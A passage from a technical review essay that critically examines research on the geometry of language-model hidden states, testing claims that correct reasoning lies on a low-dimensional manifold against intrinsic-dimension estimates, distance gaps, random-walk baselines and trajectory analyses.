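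Li and colleagues represent each answer $x$ at layer $l$ as a point $z^l(x)$, the average of the hidden states over the answer's tokens. They split the answers by exact match and use TwoNN to estimate the intrinsic dimension of each group at every layer.

For location, they measure how far each answer is from the correct ones. Let $N^l(x)$ be the five correct answers whose points are closest to that of $x$ at layer $l$, leaving out $x$ itself if it is correct. The distance is

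$$D^l(x) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{c \in N^l(x)} \left\lVert z^l(x) - z^l(c) \right\rVert$$

If errors stray from the region of correct answers, the average of $D^l$ should be larger for errors than for correct answers.

The last measurement looks for the layer at which an error leaves the region. Let $\mu^l$ and $\sigma^l$ be the mean and standard deviation of $D^l$ among the correct answers. The "divergence point" of an error is the first layer where

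$$D^l(x) > \mu^l + 2\sigma^l$$

This procedure uses the cloud of correct answers instead of fitting a manifold. Li and colleagues acknowledge that how well this works depends on how dense and varied those answers are.

### Both groups have low estimated dimension

The TwoNN estimates were far below the ambient dimension at every layer that Li and colleagues plotted, for both correct and incorrect answers. Whether correct or incorrect answers had the lower estimate depended on the model, the task and the layer. Li and colleagues suggest that each combination has its own "reasoning fingerprint".

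This result is a problem for the part of the hypothesis about dimension. If wrong answers are about as low-dimensional as right ones, low dimension is a property of answers in general and can't explain why some are correct. Li and colleagues present the result as support for the general approach of analysing hidden states with manifolds, which is a fair but much weaker conclusion.

Some of the estimates also use very few points. Exact-match grading marked 17.4% of the MATH answers from Qwen3 4B, a small text model, as correct, so TwoNN used about 87 points for the correct group and 413 for the errors. Even if every assumption of the method holds, random error is about 11% of an estimate from 87 points. The unequal group sizes can also bias the comparison.

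### Errors are farther from correct answers

The distance results are much clearer. The table gives some of the distances Li and colleagues report, averaged over all layers. The last column is the percentage by which the error distance exceeds the correct one.

| Model | Task | Accuracy | Distance, errors | Distance, correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | SNLI-VE | 76.6% | 1.45 | 0.91 | 59% |
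| Llama 3.2 11B | VQAv2 | 66.1% | 8.75 | 5.43 | 61% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | SNLI-VE | 96.3% | 2.93 | 1.79 | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | SNLI-VE | 97.8% | 5.50 | 3.70 | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | SNLI-VE | 97.2% | 25.36 | 14.18 | 79% |
| Qwen3 4B | GPQA | 26.4% | 37.31 | 29.40 | 27% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | GPQA | 32.9% | 7.78 | 6.46 | 20% |

Every gap has the predicted sign and is statistically significant, with t-statistics from about 9 to 59 against a conventional threshold of 2. The result also holds for other ways of reducing an answer to one point. For Llama 3.2 11B on SNLI-VE, the distances are 2.37 for errors and 1.45 for correct answers using only the last token's hidden state, and 2.18 and 1.37 using the largest value of each entry over all tokens. Li and colleagues preferred the plain average because it gave higher t-statistics than both of these methods and did about as well as an attention-weighted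 average.

Absolute distances mean little across models, because models differ in the overall size of their hidden states. Li and colleagues nevertheless suggest that Qwen3 30B-A3B has a more compact representation space than Qwen3 4B because its distances are about a fifth as large. Multiplying every hidden state by a constant would change those distances without changing the geometry, so only the gaps are comparable, and those are similar. The averages over layers also mostly reflect the late layers. In Qwen3 4B on GPQA, distances grow roughly a hundredfold from the first layer to the last, and the final six of 36 layers account for more than half of the total.

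Li and colleagues then trained a support vector machine, a classifier that can draw curved boundaries, to tell the groups apart at each layer. Its accuracy generally rose with depth and in some cases approached 100%. They describe the accuracies as far above chance, but the baseline should be the accuracy of always guessing "wrong" rather than 50%. That baseline is 78% for Qwen3 4B's GSM8K answers and 83% for its MATH answers. Near-perfect accuracy is still well above it, so something in the hidden states distinguishes the two groups. Two-dimensional plots of the final layer show a similar separation on SNLI-VE, but they can't show how many dimensions the original points had.

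Li and colleagues also estimated the mutual information between an answer's point and a numerical summary of the reference answer, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In the early layers, it was higher for correct answers than for errors. They conclude that correct reasoning carries more useful information from the start, but shared wording could also explain the result. In early layers, a hidden state is still close to the embedding of its token, so the average of these states mostly reflects which words the answer contains, and an answer that exactly matches the reference contains the same words.

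### Distance is not dimension

The distances show that the two groups differ in where they lie or how widely they spread. Such a difference could occur in any number of dimensions, so it does not show that the region is low-dimensional.

Suppose the correct answers are Gaussian noise with variance 1 in all 4,096 directions, and therefore have no low-dimensional structure, while the errors are noise around the same centre with twice the standard deviation. The squared distance is then about $2 \times 4{,}096$ between two random correct answers and about $(1 + 4) \times 4{,}096$ between an error and a correct answer, so the ratio of the distances is $\sqrt{5/2}$, or 1.58. With this many dimensions, nearest neighbours are almost as far away as random points, so REMA would report a gap of about 58%, which is what it reports for Llama 3.2 11B on SNLI-VE. Moving the errors to a different centre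 without changing their spread could produce the same gap.

Li and colleagues also argue that errors stray farther on harder tasks, because harder tasks have a narrower manifold that is easier to fall off. They report a "significant negative correlation" between each model's accuracy on a task and the size of its gap, with a Spearman coefficient of 0.598. But this coefficient is positive, which would mean that errors stray farther on easier tasks. Recomputing it from the printed accuracies and distances also gives +0.598, so the paper didn't just omit a minus sign, and its results contradict the explanation.

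The positive correlation probably doesn't mean much. The coefficient is 0.11 among the text tasks and −0.10 among the image tasks. Image tasks have both higher accuracy and larger gaps than text tasks, so pooling the two produces a correlation that neither kind shows by itself.

### What counts as an error

The accuracies on the text tasks are strangely low. Qwen3 4B gets 22.3% on GSM8K and 17.4% on MATH in REMA. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen, 2025), from the Alibaba team that develops the model, reports that even the base version, not yet trained to follow instructions, gets 87.79% on GSM8K and 54.10% on MATH when given four worked examples. Li and colleagues link to a later, instruction-tuned version. Qwen's model card gives that version 62.0% on GPQA, compared with 26.4% in REMA, although the two figures may not cover the same questions.

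One explanation is that exact match rejects right answers in the wrong format. A model that writes "The answer is 18 dollars" fails if the reference is "18". Li and colleagues mention this risk as a limitation that might affect "nearly correct" reasoning, but it could affect many more answers than that suggests. If Qwen3 4B solved 88% of the GSM8K problems and exact match accepted only 22%, then about 84% of the "errors" would be correct answers. The distance between the groups would mostly reflect differences in answer format, which a classifier could easily learn to detect.

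The other explanation is that the models answered without writing out any reasoning. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 30B-A3B with and without a chain of thought. To force a direct answer, they started the answer in the model's reply and let it generate at most 16 more tokens. The model then got 37.3% on GSM8K and 32.0% on the numerical problems in the same set of 500 MATH questions, compared with 95.2% and 87.3% with a chain of thought. In REMA, the same model gets 35.0% and 28.0%.

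Other models' scores in REMA also resemble scores for direct answers. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B scores 9% on GSM8K when it answers directly, in about one token, and 85% with a chain of thought. Llama 3.2 11B, which adds image input to that model, scores 12.2% in REMA. *When Should LLMs Reason?* (2026) tests the two smallest text models in REMA, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B, and finds that a chain of thought substantially raises the accuracy of both on mathematics benchmarks, including GSM8K. So we would expect these models to score roughly 10% or 20% if they had to answer without a chain of thought.

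This isn't conclusive, since a strict enough matching rule could produce any score. There is also some evidence against the direct-answer explanation. When Ariel and colleagues asked for a final answer without mentioning intermediate steps, practically every GSM8K answer ran past 16 tokens. Models write out their reasoning by default, so the direct-answer explanation requires that a prompt or a length limit stopped them. Both explanations may be partly true, but direct answers seem more likely because the scores for Qwen3 30B-A3B on two benchmarks are close.

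Under either explanation, the text results are poor evidence about correct reasoning. If the format explanation is right, most of the responses labeled as errors are not errors. If the direct-answer explanation is right, the labels may be fine, but each point is an average over a few tokens that state an answer, with no written reasoning. The hidden states could still reflect computation that the model does while reading the question, but that isn't the chain of thought that the phrase "reasoning manifold" suggests.

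Another problem with GPQA is that Qwen3 4B scored close to chance. The questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%, or about 112 correct answers, and the model scored 26.4%, or about 118. If it was mostly guessing, its correct answers are close to a random subset of all its answers, and there is no reason to expect a random subset to have its own region.

### Two tables with exchanged labels

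In the appendix, Li and colleagues check whether the distance result for Qwen3 4B on GPQA depends on the number of neighbours or the sample size. The tables for both checks contradict the main result. With five neighbours and all the data, the distance is larger for correct answers than for errors at all 36 layers. At the last layer, it is 176.86 for correct answers and 139.63 for errors.

Li and colleagues interpret the two tables inconsistently, although the five-neighbour column in one is identical to the all-data column in the other. For the table that varies the number of neighbours, they write that errors are consistently farther away, but the columns show the reverse. For the table that varies the sample size, they accept the reversed order and suggest that correct reasoning about hard science questions may need to explore a wider space, while errors may come from "collapsing" too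 early into a compact region around a wrong answer.

The printed numbers suggest a simpler explanation. Over the 36 layers, the column labelled "correct" averages 37.31 and the column labelled "error" averages 29.40. The main results give the same two distances for the same model and task but with the labels reversed, so one pair of labels must be wrong.

The appendix labels are more likely to be wrong than the main labels, because that would make GPQA agree with the other tasks and because of how the distances change with the number of neighbours. In that case, the pattern that collapsing errors were meant to explain is only a misprint. If the main labels are wrong instead, errors on GPQA are closer to the correct answers than the correct answers are to each other, and the hypothesis fails for this model and task.

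### A gap that shrinks with the number of neighbours

The next table gives the appendix's averages over all layers, with the labels corrected on the assumption that the main results are right.

| Neighbours | Errors | Correct | Gap | Gap if correct answers count themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.31 | 29.40 | 27% | 25% |
| 10 | 39.31 | 35.26 | 11% | 11% |
| 15 | 41.03 | 38.35 | 7% | 7% |
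| 20 | 42.36 | 40.40 | 5% | 5% |

The last column comes from a hypothetical programming mistake. When software looks up the five nearest correct answers to a point that is also a correct answer, the nearest one is the point itself, at distance zero. If the analyst forgets to remove it, the average covers four real distances and a zero, so it is 4/5 of what it should be. An incorrect answer is never in the set of correct answers, so its average is unaffected. Two identical groups would then show a gap of about 25% with five neighbours, 11% with ten, 7% with 15 and 5% with 20.

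The match is very close. It is not obvious why a real difference in location or spread would shrink in just this way. Removing the assumed zeros leaves almost no gap on GPQA, which is also what one would expect if the correct answers there are mostly lucky guesses.

This inference is based on rounded averages and may be mistaken. Li and colleagues write that they do exclude each answer from its own neighbours. They have not published their code, so outsiders can't check this, and there seems to be no independent replication.

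Even if the same slip affects the other results, it doesn't explain all of them. Dividing the ratios by 1.25 would cut the gaps on the image tasks listed earlier from 49–79% to 19–43%. For Qwen3 30B-A3B on GPQA, incorrect answers would be about 4% closer than correct ones. The image tasks are the strongest evidence for the view because their accuracies look normal, the gaps appear in several models, and the gaps would remain even if the slip affected them.

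It is less clear what these results are evidence of. Each SNLI-VE question has one of only two right answers, and if a model replies with a word or two, the average hidden state will mostly reflect which words it wrote. Qwen2.5-VL 3B made only about 44 errors on 2,000 SNLI-VE questions, so a few replies in unusual wording, which exact match would count as errors, could account for a good part of the gap. Errors may also be more common on unusual pictures or difficult sentences, and only a comparison of right and wrong answers to the same question can rule that out.

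### Most errors never cross the threshold

If errors leave the region of correct answers, most should cross REMA's threshold at some point. Li and colleagues report how many did for Qwen2.5-VL 3B on two tasks, using the usual threshold of two standard deviations above the correct mean and a looser one of one standard deviation. The table lists the layers where errors first crossed.

| First crossing | AI2D, 1 s.d. | AI2D, 2 s.d. | MathVista, 1 s.d. | MathVista, 2 s.d. |
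|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 0–7 | 270 | 55 | 100 | 35 |
| Layers 8–15 | 9 | 13 | 39 | 7 |
| Layers 16–23 | 17 | 12 | 52 | 8 |
| Layers 24–31 | 23 | 25 | 51 | 60 |
| Layers 32 and above | 12 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 331 | 115 | 244 | 111 |

The model's accuracies imply about 818 errors on AI2D and 442 on MathVista. With a threshold of two standard deviations, only 14% of the AI2D errors and 25% of the MathVista errors cross it at any layer. Even with a threshold of one standard deviation, 60% of the AI2D errors and 45% of the MathVista errors never cross it. Most errors on these tasks therefore stay among the correct answers at every layer, by REMA's criterion.

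Some correct answers must also cross the line. If their distances followed a normal distribution, 2.3% would be more than two standard deviations above the mean at any given layer. Over 36 layers, the share that crosses at least once would be between 2.3%, if the same answers cross at every layer, and 56%, if crossings at different layers were independent. Without the actual share, one can't tell whether 14% is a lot.

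The location of the divergence can also change with the threshold. On MathVista, first crossings are most common in layers 0 to 7 with the looser threshold but in layers 24 to 31 with the stricter one. Li and colleagues think this is useful, because a loose threshold may catch subtle early deviations and a strict one severe late deviations. But it also means that the analyst's choice of threshold partly determines the layer where reasoning "begins to go off-track." On AI2D, first crossings are most common in the early layers with both thresholds, where hidden states still depend heavily on which words are in the text.

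A more basic problem with treating the divergence point as the origin of a mistake is that it identifies the layer at which two sets of averages differ, not the step at which the reasoning went wrong. Each token passes through every layer, and REMA averages over all the tokens of an answer. The average at layer 3 therefore includes the layer-3 states of the last tokens, which the model processed after it had run every layer on the earlier ones. An error that first appears in the middle of a solution can show up at layer 3 because everything written after the mistake differs from a correct solution.

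### Other versions of the idea

*Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) proposes a version that avoids this difficulty. Its method, GeoReason, averages the hidden states within each step, turning a solution into a sequence of points. Correct reasoning may pass through many different regions, but the moves from one step to the next should stay close to a manifold of coherent transitions, and the first error should appear as a sudden departure from it. The method first learns what normal transitions look like from solutions with each step labelled right or wrong, then trains a second detector that needs only the hidden states. Unlike the hypothesis behind REMA, this one allows correct solutions to be spread out as long as their steps are regular. It also fits better with the idea that correctness constrains each step.

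*Student Guides Teacher* (2026) starts from the opposite hypothesis, that failed reasoning is low-dimensional. When reasoning collapses into repetition or loops, successive hidden states should become more alike, and the effective rank of the trajectory should fall as the model enters a low-dimensional "Bias Manifold". The two hypotheses could both be right about different failures, since a model that repeats itself has little in common with one that makes a single slip in otherwise sensible algebra.

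After describing the compact errors in their appendix, Li and colleagues write that their core finding is the consistent difference between correct and incorrect answers, and that which group is more spread out may depend on the model and the task. This is much weaker than their earlier claim that errors stray from a compact region of correct reasoning. Correct and incorrect answers differ in length, wording and subject, so some geometric difference between them would be expected even if no reasoning manifold existed.

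## The view that all generation is low-dimensional, right or wrong

Li and colleagues' low dimension estimates for wrong answers would be unsurprising if language models' activations were generally low-dimensional during text generation. Ma and colleagues made the strongest case for that view in May 2026.

### Few dimensions in every model

Ma and colleagues used questions from the "Other" category of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers many academic and professional subjects. This category mixes general and commonsense topics. They tested models from four open families: Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), Qwen3 (0.6 to 32 billion), four sizes of Gemma 3, and three of the smaller models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. Each model wrote one answer per question, with tokens sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which favors likely tokens but keeps some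 randomness.

The estimated dimension of a trajectory fell from the early layers to the later ones and then levelled off, often below ten. Newer models levelled off more consistently than older ones. But when Ma and colleagues compared the final-layer estimates with benchmark performance, the models with the lowest dimensions often did no better than models with slightly higher ones, and some did worse. They conclude that low dimension is necessary for structured reasoning but not sufficient. Their data support the claim that it isn't sufficient, but can't support the claim that it's necessary, because every model had a low estimate and they couldn't test whether a high-dimensional model would fail.

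Ma and colleagues compared models with one another and did not separate correct answers from wrong ones. The models, particularly the smallest, surely got many questions wrong, so the low estimates probably cover wrong answers as well. Li and colleagues' figures are still the more direct evidence that errors are low-dimensional too.

One of the paper's figure captions describes the estimator as a two-nearest-neighbour method, but the formula in the Methods is for the tight local intrinsic dimensionality estimator (TLE). For each hidden state, TLE takes the 20 nearest neighbours and uses the distances among them as well as their distances from that state, which extracts more information from a small neighbourhood. The final estimate is the average over all the states in an answer. The difference matters because 20 neighbours are a sizeable part of a short answer, making up a tenth of the trajectory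 if the answer has 200 tokens.

### Information volume and the combined score

Since dimension alone doesn't predict performance, Ma and colleagues add a second quantity, which they call information volume. Take an answer of $T$ tokens at a layer where each hidden state has $d$ entries. Subtract the average state from every state and write the results as the columns of a $d \times T$ matrix $Z$. The information volume is

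$$V = \frac{1}{2}\log\det\left(I + \frac{d}{T} Z Z^\top\right) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \log(1 + d\lambda_i)$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the variances along the principal components. A similar formula in coding theory approximates how much information it takes to record a vector to within a fixed error. Every direction in which the states vary adds something to $V$, and directions with more variance add more.

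In every model, $V$ rose with depth while the estimated dimension fell. Ma and colleagues interpret this as focusing, in which deeper layers suppress noise and amplify the variation that matters for the task. A simpler explanation for the rise in $V$ is that hidden states get larger with depth. If every state becomes ten times as long, every variance becomes a hundred times as large, and $V$ gains about 2.3 for each direction whose variance was already well above $1/d$, while the intrinsic dimension stays the same. In Li and colleagues' results for Qwen3 4B, distances between answers grew about a hundredfold from the first layer to the last, which would add about 4.6 per direction even if the trajectory kept the same shape.

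The combined score, which they call reasoning health, is

$$\mathcal{H} = \log(D_{\text{world}}) \cdot \frac{V}{\exp(\varepsilon D_{\text{stim}})}$$

$D_{\text{stim}}$ is the dimension of the trajectories, and $D_{\text{world}}$ is the dimension of the model's full token embedding table, which Ma and colleagues treat as a measure of how much the model can express. The parameter $\varepsilon$ controls how heavily the score penalises high-dimensional trajectories. They fixed it at 0.1 in advance for all models and did not tune it to any benchmark. The score had a Spearman rank correlation above 0.9 with published results on every benchmark they tried.

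That result is striking for a score that uses no answer labels, but model size could explain much of it. Ma and colleagues do not state how many models they included in the correlation. The total can't be much more than about 20, even if they used every published size in the ranges they list, and many of those are the same model at different sizes. In such a set, almost any quantity that grows with model size will correlate strongly with benchmark scores.

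Information volume grows with model size. Suppose every entry of the hidden state varies independently with a variance of 1, and the answer has many more tokens than the state has entries. Then $V$ is about 3,450 for a model with 1,000 entries per state and about 35,900 for one with 8,000, a tenfold difference. Real hidden states are much less evenly spread, so the true difference is presumably smaller. Lowering $D_{\text{stim}}$ from 10 to 5 raises the score by only 65%, and raising $D_{\text{world}}$ from 1,000 to 8,000 raises it by 30%. Longer answers can also increase $V$, because $T$ tokens allow at most $T-1$ directions of variation, and models trained to reason at length tend to score well on reasoning benchmarks. Ma and colleagues don't report the obvious check of whether the number of parameters predicts the benchmark results just as well.

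Their control analyses are also hard to accept as described. In one, they shuffled the order of the states in each trajectory and recomputed both measures. Neither measure depends on order, so shuffling can't change the result. Yet they write that their controls "did not reproduce the stable, compact manifolds". The same sentence covers a control in which they shortened the trajectories to check that unusually long answers weren't responsible for the low-dimensional structure. If shortening did remove that structure, then it depends on trajectory length.

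Their experiment on variety presents a similar puzzle. They divided the questions into 13 types and added one type at a time. The estimated dimension rose as they added types, but more slowly in models with a higher $D_{\text{world}}$. If they estimated the dimension of each answer separately and then averaged, as the Methods describe, more variety between questions wouldn't by itself raise the average. Perhaps they pooled tokens from different answers in this experiment, or the types they added later produced higher-dimensional answers.

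### Dimensions measured before the answer begins

*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) also reports low intrinsic dimension for reasoning in law, science, programming and mathematics, based on over 25,000 answers by Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. The paper's discussion gives an intrinsic dimension of about 20 to 25 in all four domains and at both model sizes, but its results section gives 15 to 25. The number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance ranges much more widely, from 92 to 501. Anderson concludes that reasoning has a stable low-dimensional core, and that domain and scale change how this core is arranged in the larger space.

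However, Anderson computed both numbers from hidden states at the last token of the prompt, one per problem, before the model had written any reasoning. The intrinsic dimension is the median Levina–Bickel estimate with ten neighbours over a random sample of these states. It therefore measures how the problems in a benchmark differ from one another in the model's final layer. Viswanathan and colleagues typically found a dimension on the order of 40 for the last tokens of ordinary prompts. A benchmark whose problems all use one template would plausibly give a lower figure.

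The linear dimensions are also limited by the number of problems in each benchmark. The programming benchmark has only 164 problems, so it can't have more than 163 components. Anderson describes programming as the most compact domain because it needs only 115 components in the small model and 92 in the large one, but those are 71% and 56% of the maximum. The science benchmark, with 500 problems, needs 237 and 235, or about 47% of its maximum. Relative to the number of problems, programming is therefore less compact than science.

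The value of 501 is also suspicious. It appears for mathematics in both models and for law in the small one. Anderson also gives the ratio of this dimension to the median number of components needed within a single answer. Dividing the dimension by that ratio gives a median of 51 components for mathematics in both models and for law and science in the small one. A program would return values like 501 and 51 if it computed only the first 500 or 50 components and never reached 95% of the variance. If so, the finding that mathematics has exactly the same dimension at both scales shows only that both values exceed 500. The tenfold "untangling" of legal reasoning in the larger model would also be unreliable, because it depends on the value of 51.

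### Disagreement about which layers are low-dimensional

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) measured the correlation dimension of the reasoning itself. They treated a language model as a dynamical system and looked for signs of chaos, meaning that the system stays within bounds but tiny differences in its starting point grow quickly. They used the 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models, which has 28 layers and 1,536 entries per hidden state, and always took the most likely token.

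In the first layer, the hidden states looked like random vectors, apart from exact repeats where the same token occurred twice. In the last layer, the number of close pairs grew with distance as expected for a low-dimensional set. Jaca and colleagues give no figure for the dimension in the text and say that the result is not precise, because it depends on how distance is measured. Any figure would also need careful interpretation because their context window was only 3,096 tokens. By the Eckmann–Ruelle argument, a dimension estimated from a slope that holds over a tenfold range of distances could not exceed about 7 with that many points. The example prompts they print ask for essays on spacecraft propulsion and childhood development, so there are no right and wrong answers to compare.

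The structure in the last layer broke down when the model sampled its tokens at a temperature of 0.6. This seems to conflict with the view that all generation is low-dimensional, since Ma and colleagues sampled at 0.7 and reported low-dimensional trajectories in the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. The two estimators differ, which may be enough to explain the conflict. Repetition could also explain it, because small models that always choose the most likely token can get stuck repeating phrases, and a trajectory that keeps returning to the same places will look low-dimensional. Jaca and colleagues found periodic patterns in the hidden states when the model wrote lists or reused a template.

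They also disagree about token embeddings. Ma and colleagues report that the embeddings have an intrinsic dimension close to the ambient dimension, and conclude that the drop during generation must come from inference itself. Jaca and colleagues find that the roughly 150,000 embeddings in their model have a correlation dimension well below that of random vectors. Neighbour-based estimators usually give far too low a value when the true dimension is in the thousands, so an estimate close to the ambient dimension would be surprising even for pure noise.

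*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* finds the lowest dimension in the middle of the network instead of at the end. It applies the Levina–Bickel estimator with 20 neighbours to the pooled tokens of 50 GSM8K answers. The dip appears in five models from the Qwen3, Llama and Gemma families, though it is less distinct in Gemma. The paper suggests that the middle layers convert information about particular words into abstract rules, and its other tests fit this explanation. For example, classifiers trained to recognise a pattern such as ABBA in one set of words worked better on a second set when they used what the middle layers add to the hidden state.

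The dip itself is weaker evidence. At most 30 tokens were taken from each answer, so a state's 20 nearest neighbours could include two thirds of the tokens taken from its own answer. They could also come from the same stock phrase at the start of other answers. Dimension also varies across layers on ordinary text, so a dip on GSM8K may have nothing to do with reasoning.

### Half of the movement lies outside 40 dimensions

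Generation looks much less low-dimensional in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (Carson and Reisizadeh, 2025). The study recorded the final-layer hidden state at the end of each sentence for eight models on several reasoning benchmarks. This gave about 9,800 trajectories with 40,000 moves from one sentence to the next. The first 40 principal components of these moves explained only about half of their variance.

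There is some doubt about the 50% figure, because the main text attributes it to the hidden states and the appendix attributes it to the changes between them. The appendix also gives a residual of 0.50 for a formula that includes a square root. Taken literally, this means that a quarter of the variance remains, so the 40 components would hold 75%. The eight models also have hidden states of different lengths, so they can't simply go into the same principal component analysis, and Carson and Reisizadeh don't explain how they combined them.

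Carson and Reisizadeh call the 40-dimensional subspace a manifold, but they don't claim that reasoning stays in it. They chose 40 dimensions because fitting their model of the dynamics in thousands is impractical. That model switches between four sets of linear rules that predict each sentence's state from the previous one. On test data, it explained 74% of the variation in the next state, compared with 60% for a version without the projection. So the subspace is useful for prediction, though the advantage could come from having fewer parameters.

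In a separate experiment on misinformation, 40 components accounted for about 87% of the variance. The points were the hidden states themselves, taken from about 3,000 chains of around 50 sentences, with each entry rescaled to the same variance. The chains covered only 12 misinformation themes, so a few directions that distinguish the themes could explain much of that variance.

### Why the figures differ

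These results don't contradict one another as much as the numbers suggest, because no two of them measure the same thing.

| Work | Points | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Every token of one answer, final layer | TLE, 20 neighbours | Often below 10 |
| Anderson | Last prompt token, one per problem | Levina–Bickel, 10 neighbours | 15 to 25 |
| Anderson | Last prompt token, one per problem | Components for 95% of variance | 92 to 501 |
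| Jaca and colleagues | Every token of one answer, last layer | Correlation dimension | Low, no figure given |
| *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* | First 30 tokens of 50 answers, pooled | Levina–Bickel, 20 neighbours | Dip in middle layers |
| Carson and Reisizadeh | Changes between sentences, small ones removed | Variance in 40 components | About 50% |
| Carson and Reisizadeh | Sentence-end states in 50-step chains | Variance in 40 components | About 87% |

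The estimates differ most between neighbour-based methods, which give dimensions below 25, and linear methods, which give dimensions in the hundreds. Both can be correct if the states lie on a curved surface or are noise with unequal variances. None of these works compares its estimates with matched noise.

It also matters whether a study measures hidden states or the changes between them. Hidden states from the same answer share a subject, and states from different answers differ partly because their subjects do. Subtracting one sentence's state from the next removes much of what the two share and leaves what varies from sentence to sentence. There is no reason to expect that variation to lie in only a few directions. Carson and Reisizadeh also discarded the smallest changes, so their figure describes the larger ones.

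### What a random walk looks like

A trajectory can also appear low-dimensional simply because it is a path. The standard example is a random walk, in which each point is the previous point plus a random step. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) derives the principal components of such a walk. The paper focuses on the path a network's weights take during training, but the mathematics also applies to other paths.

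In a space with many more dimensions than the walk has steps, two random steps are almost always nearly perpendicular. The squared distance between two points on the walk is then proportional to the number of steps between them. All the distances depend only on timing, so every long walk has essentially the same shape. At step $t$ of $n$, the position along the $k$-th principal component is proportional to $\cos(\pi k t/n)$, and the variance along it is proportional to $1/k^2$. Because the sum of $1/k^2$ over all $k$ is $\pi^2/6$, the $k$-th component's share of the variance is

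$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

The first component therefore accounts for 61% of the variance, the second for 15% and the third for 7%. Six components are enough for 90% and twelve for 95%, even though every step goes in a new direction and nothing confines the walk.

Plots of a random walk are also misleading. Along the first principal component, the walk moves steadily from one end to the other, which could easily be mistaken for progress towards an answer. A plot of the first two components shows a smooth arch. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and obtained almost exactly the predicted curves.

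Neighbour-based estimators have the same problem. From a point in the middle of the walk, there are two points at distance 1 (one step before and one step after), two at distance $\sqrt2$, two at $\sqrt3$, and so on. The 20 nearest neighbours are the ten points on either side, and the farthest are at distance $\sqrt{10}$. Putting these distances into the Levina–Bickel formula gives

$$\hat d = \left[\frac{1}{19}\sum_{m=1}^{9}\ln\frac{10}{m}\right]^{-1} \approx 2.4$$

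The estimate approaches 2 as the number of neighbours increases, because the number of points within distance $r$ grows like $r^2$. The correlation dimension is 2 for the same reason. A walk through thousands of dimensions can therefore have a lower estimated dimension than the trajectories of Ma and colleagues.

### Which claims survive the comparison

The comparison matters most if real trajectories resemble random walks, and they don't seem to at the level of single tokens. Anderson measured the cosine of the angle between consecutive changes in the final-layer hidden state. It was about −0.4 in every domain and at both scales, which Anderson interprets as a universal oscillation in how transformers reason. For a random walk, the cosine would be 0. For independent states, it would be −0.5 even without any oscillation, because each state is added in one change and subtracted in the next.

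A value of −0.4 is thus much closer to independent draws than to a random walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also analysed an intermediate case, a random walk that is constantly pulled back towards a centre. A stronger pull spreads the variance more evenly over the components. If the hidden states behaved like this, a value of −0.4 would mean a correlation of only 0.2 between one token's state and the next. The number of components within each answer is also evidence against a random walk, which would need only about 12 to account for 95% of the variance. In the 70-billion-parameter model, Anderson's ratios imply that a typical law answer needs about 280 and a typical science answer about 230, with at most 513 states per answer.

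A low estimate from Ma and colleagues probably doesn't come from the kind of drift that makes a random walk look low-dimensional. With a correlation of 0.2 between successive states and unlimited dimensions, the Levina–Bickel estimate with 20 neighbours would be about 70, not below ten. If their models behave like Llama and TLE responds similarly, something else must lower the estimate, such as repeated tokens, unequal variances or a real low-dimensional surface. Still, a small number alone doesn't show that a model's reasoning "collapses" into a confined region, because an unconfined random walk can give a smaller one.

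The correlation dimension in *Chaos in reason* is more open to doubt. Jaca and colleagues compare their trajectories with independent random vectors, which have no order in time, so the comparison can't distinguish a low-dimensional attractor from a path whose neighbouring points are close together. Theiler's standard remedy is to exclude pairs of tokens that are close in the text, but they don't describe doing this. The middle-layer dip in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* has a similar weakness. If hidden states change more smoothly from token to token in the middle layers than in the first and last layers, the estimate would fall in the middle layers even if the states were no more confined.

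Anderson's estimates of intrinsic dimension are unaffected because they use one state per problem rather than a path. Carson and Reisizadeh's figure for changes between sentences is also unaffected, because taking differences turns a random walk back into its independent steps. If those steps were equally likely to go in any direction, 40 components would hold only a few per cent of the variance. They hold half, so moves between sentences favour certain directions but are not confined to them.

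Ma and colleagues' negative finding also holds. Whatever their estimator measures, it gave low values for both strong and weak models, and the strongest models did not consistently have the lowest values.

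## The view that correctness shows in the path taken or in a few directions

A dimension estimate gives one number for a whole point cloud, so the activations for right and wrong answers can have the same dimension and still differ in other ways. Even if the states are not low-dimensional, correct solutions might take a different route through activation space, or a few directions in the hidden state might be enough to tell right answers from wrong ones.

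### Wrong solutions move less in their last steps

Sun and colleagues argue that correctness shows in the path a model's activations take. They measured how far the final-layer hidden state moved from one step boundary to the next while the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B solved GSM8K problems.

| Transition | Correct | Incorrect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 to Step 2 | 170.11 | 169.83 | −0.2% |
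| Second-last step to last step | 79.91 | 75.65 | −5% |
| Last step to answer marker | 115.01 | 101.62 | −12% |

The 95% confidence intervals of correct and incorrect solutions do not overlap for the two late transitions. The state also changes direction less in incorrect solutions. Over the last transition, the cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between the two states) is 0.29 for incorrect solutions and 0.35 for correct ones.

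Sun and colleagues infer a common starting path from equal early distances, but this is weak evidence because two paths can cover the same distance in different directions. The states precede the markers, so the first row covers only the writing of Step 1. If the reply opens with "Step 1", the starting state belongs to the prompt's last token, which is the same for every question. The late differences are better evidence because the solutions have had time to separate by then.

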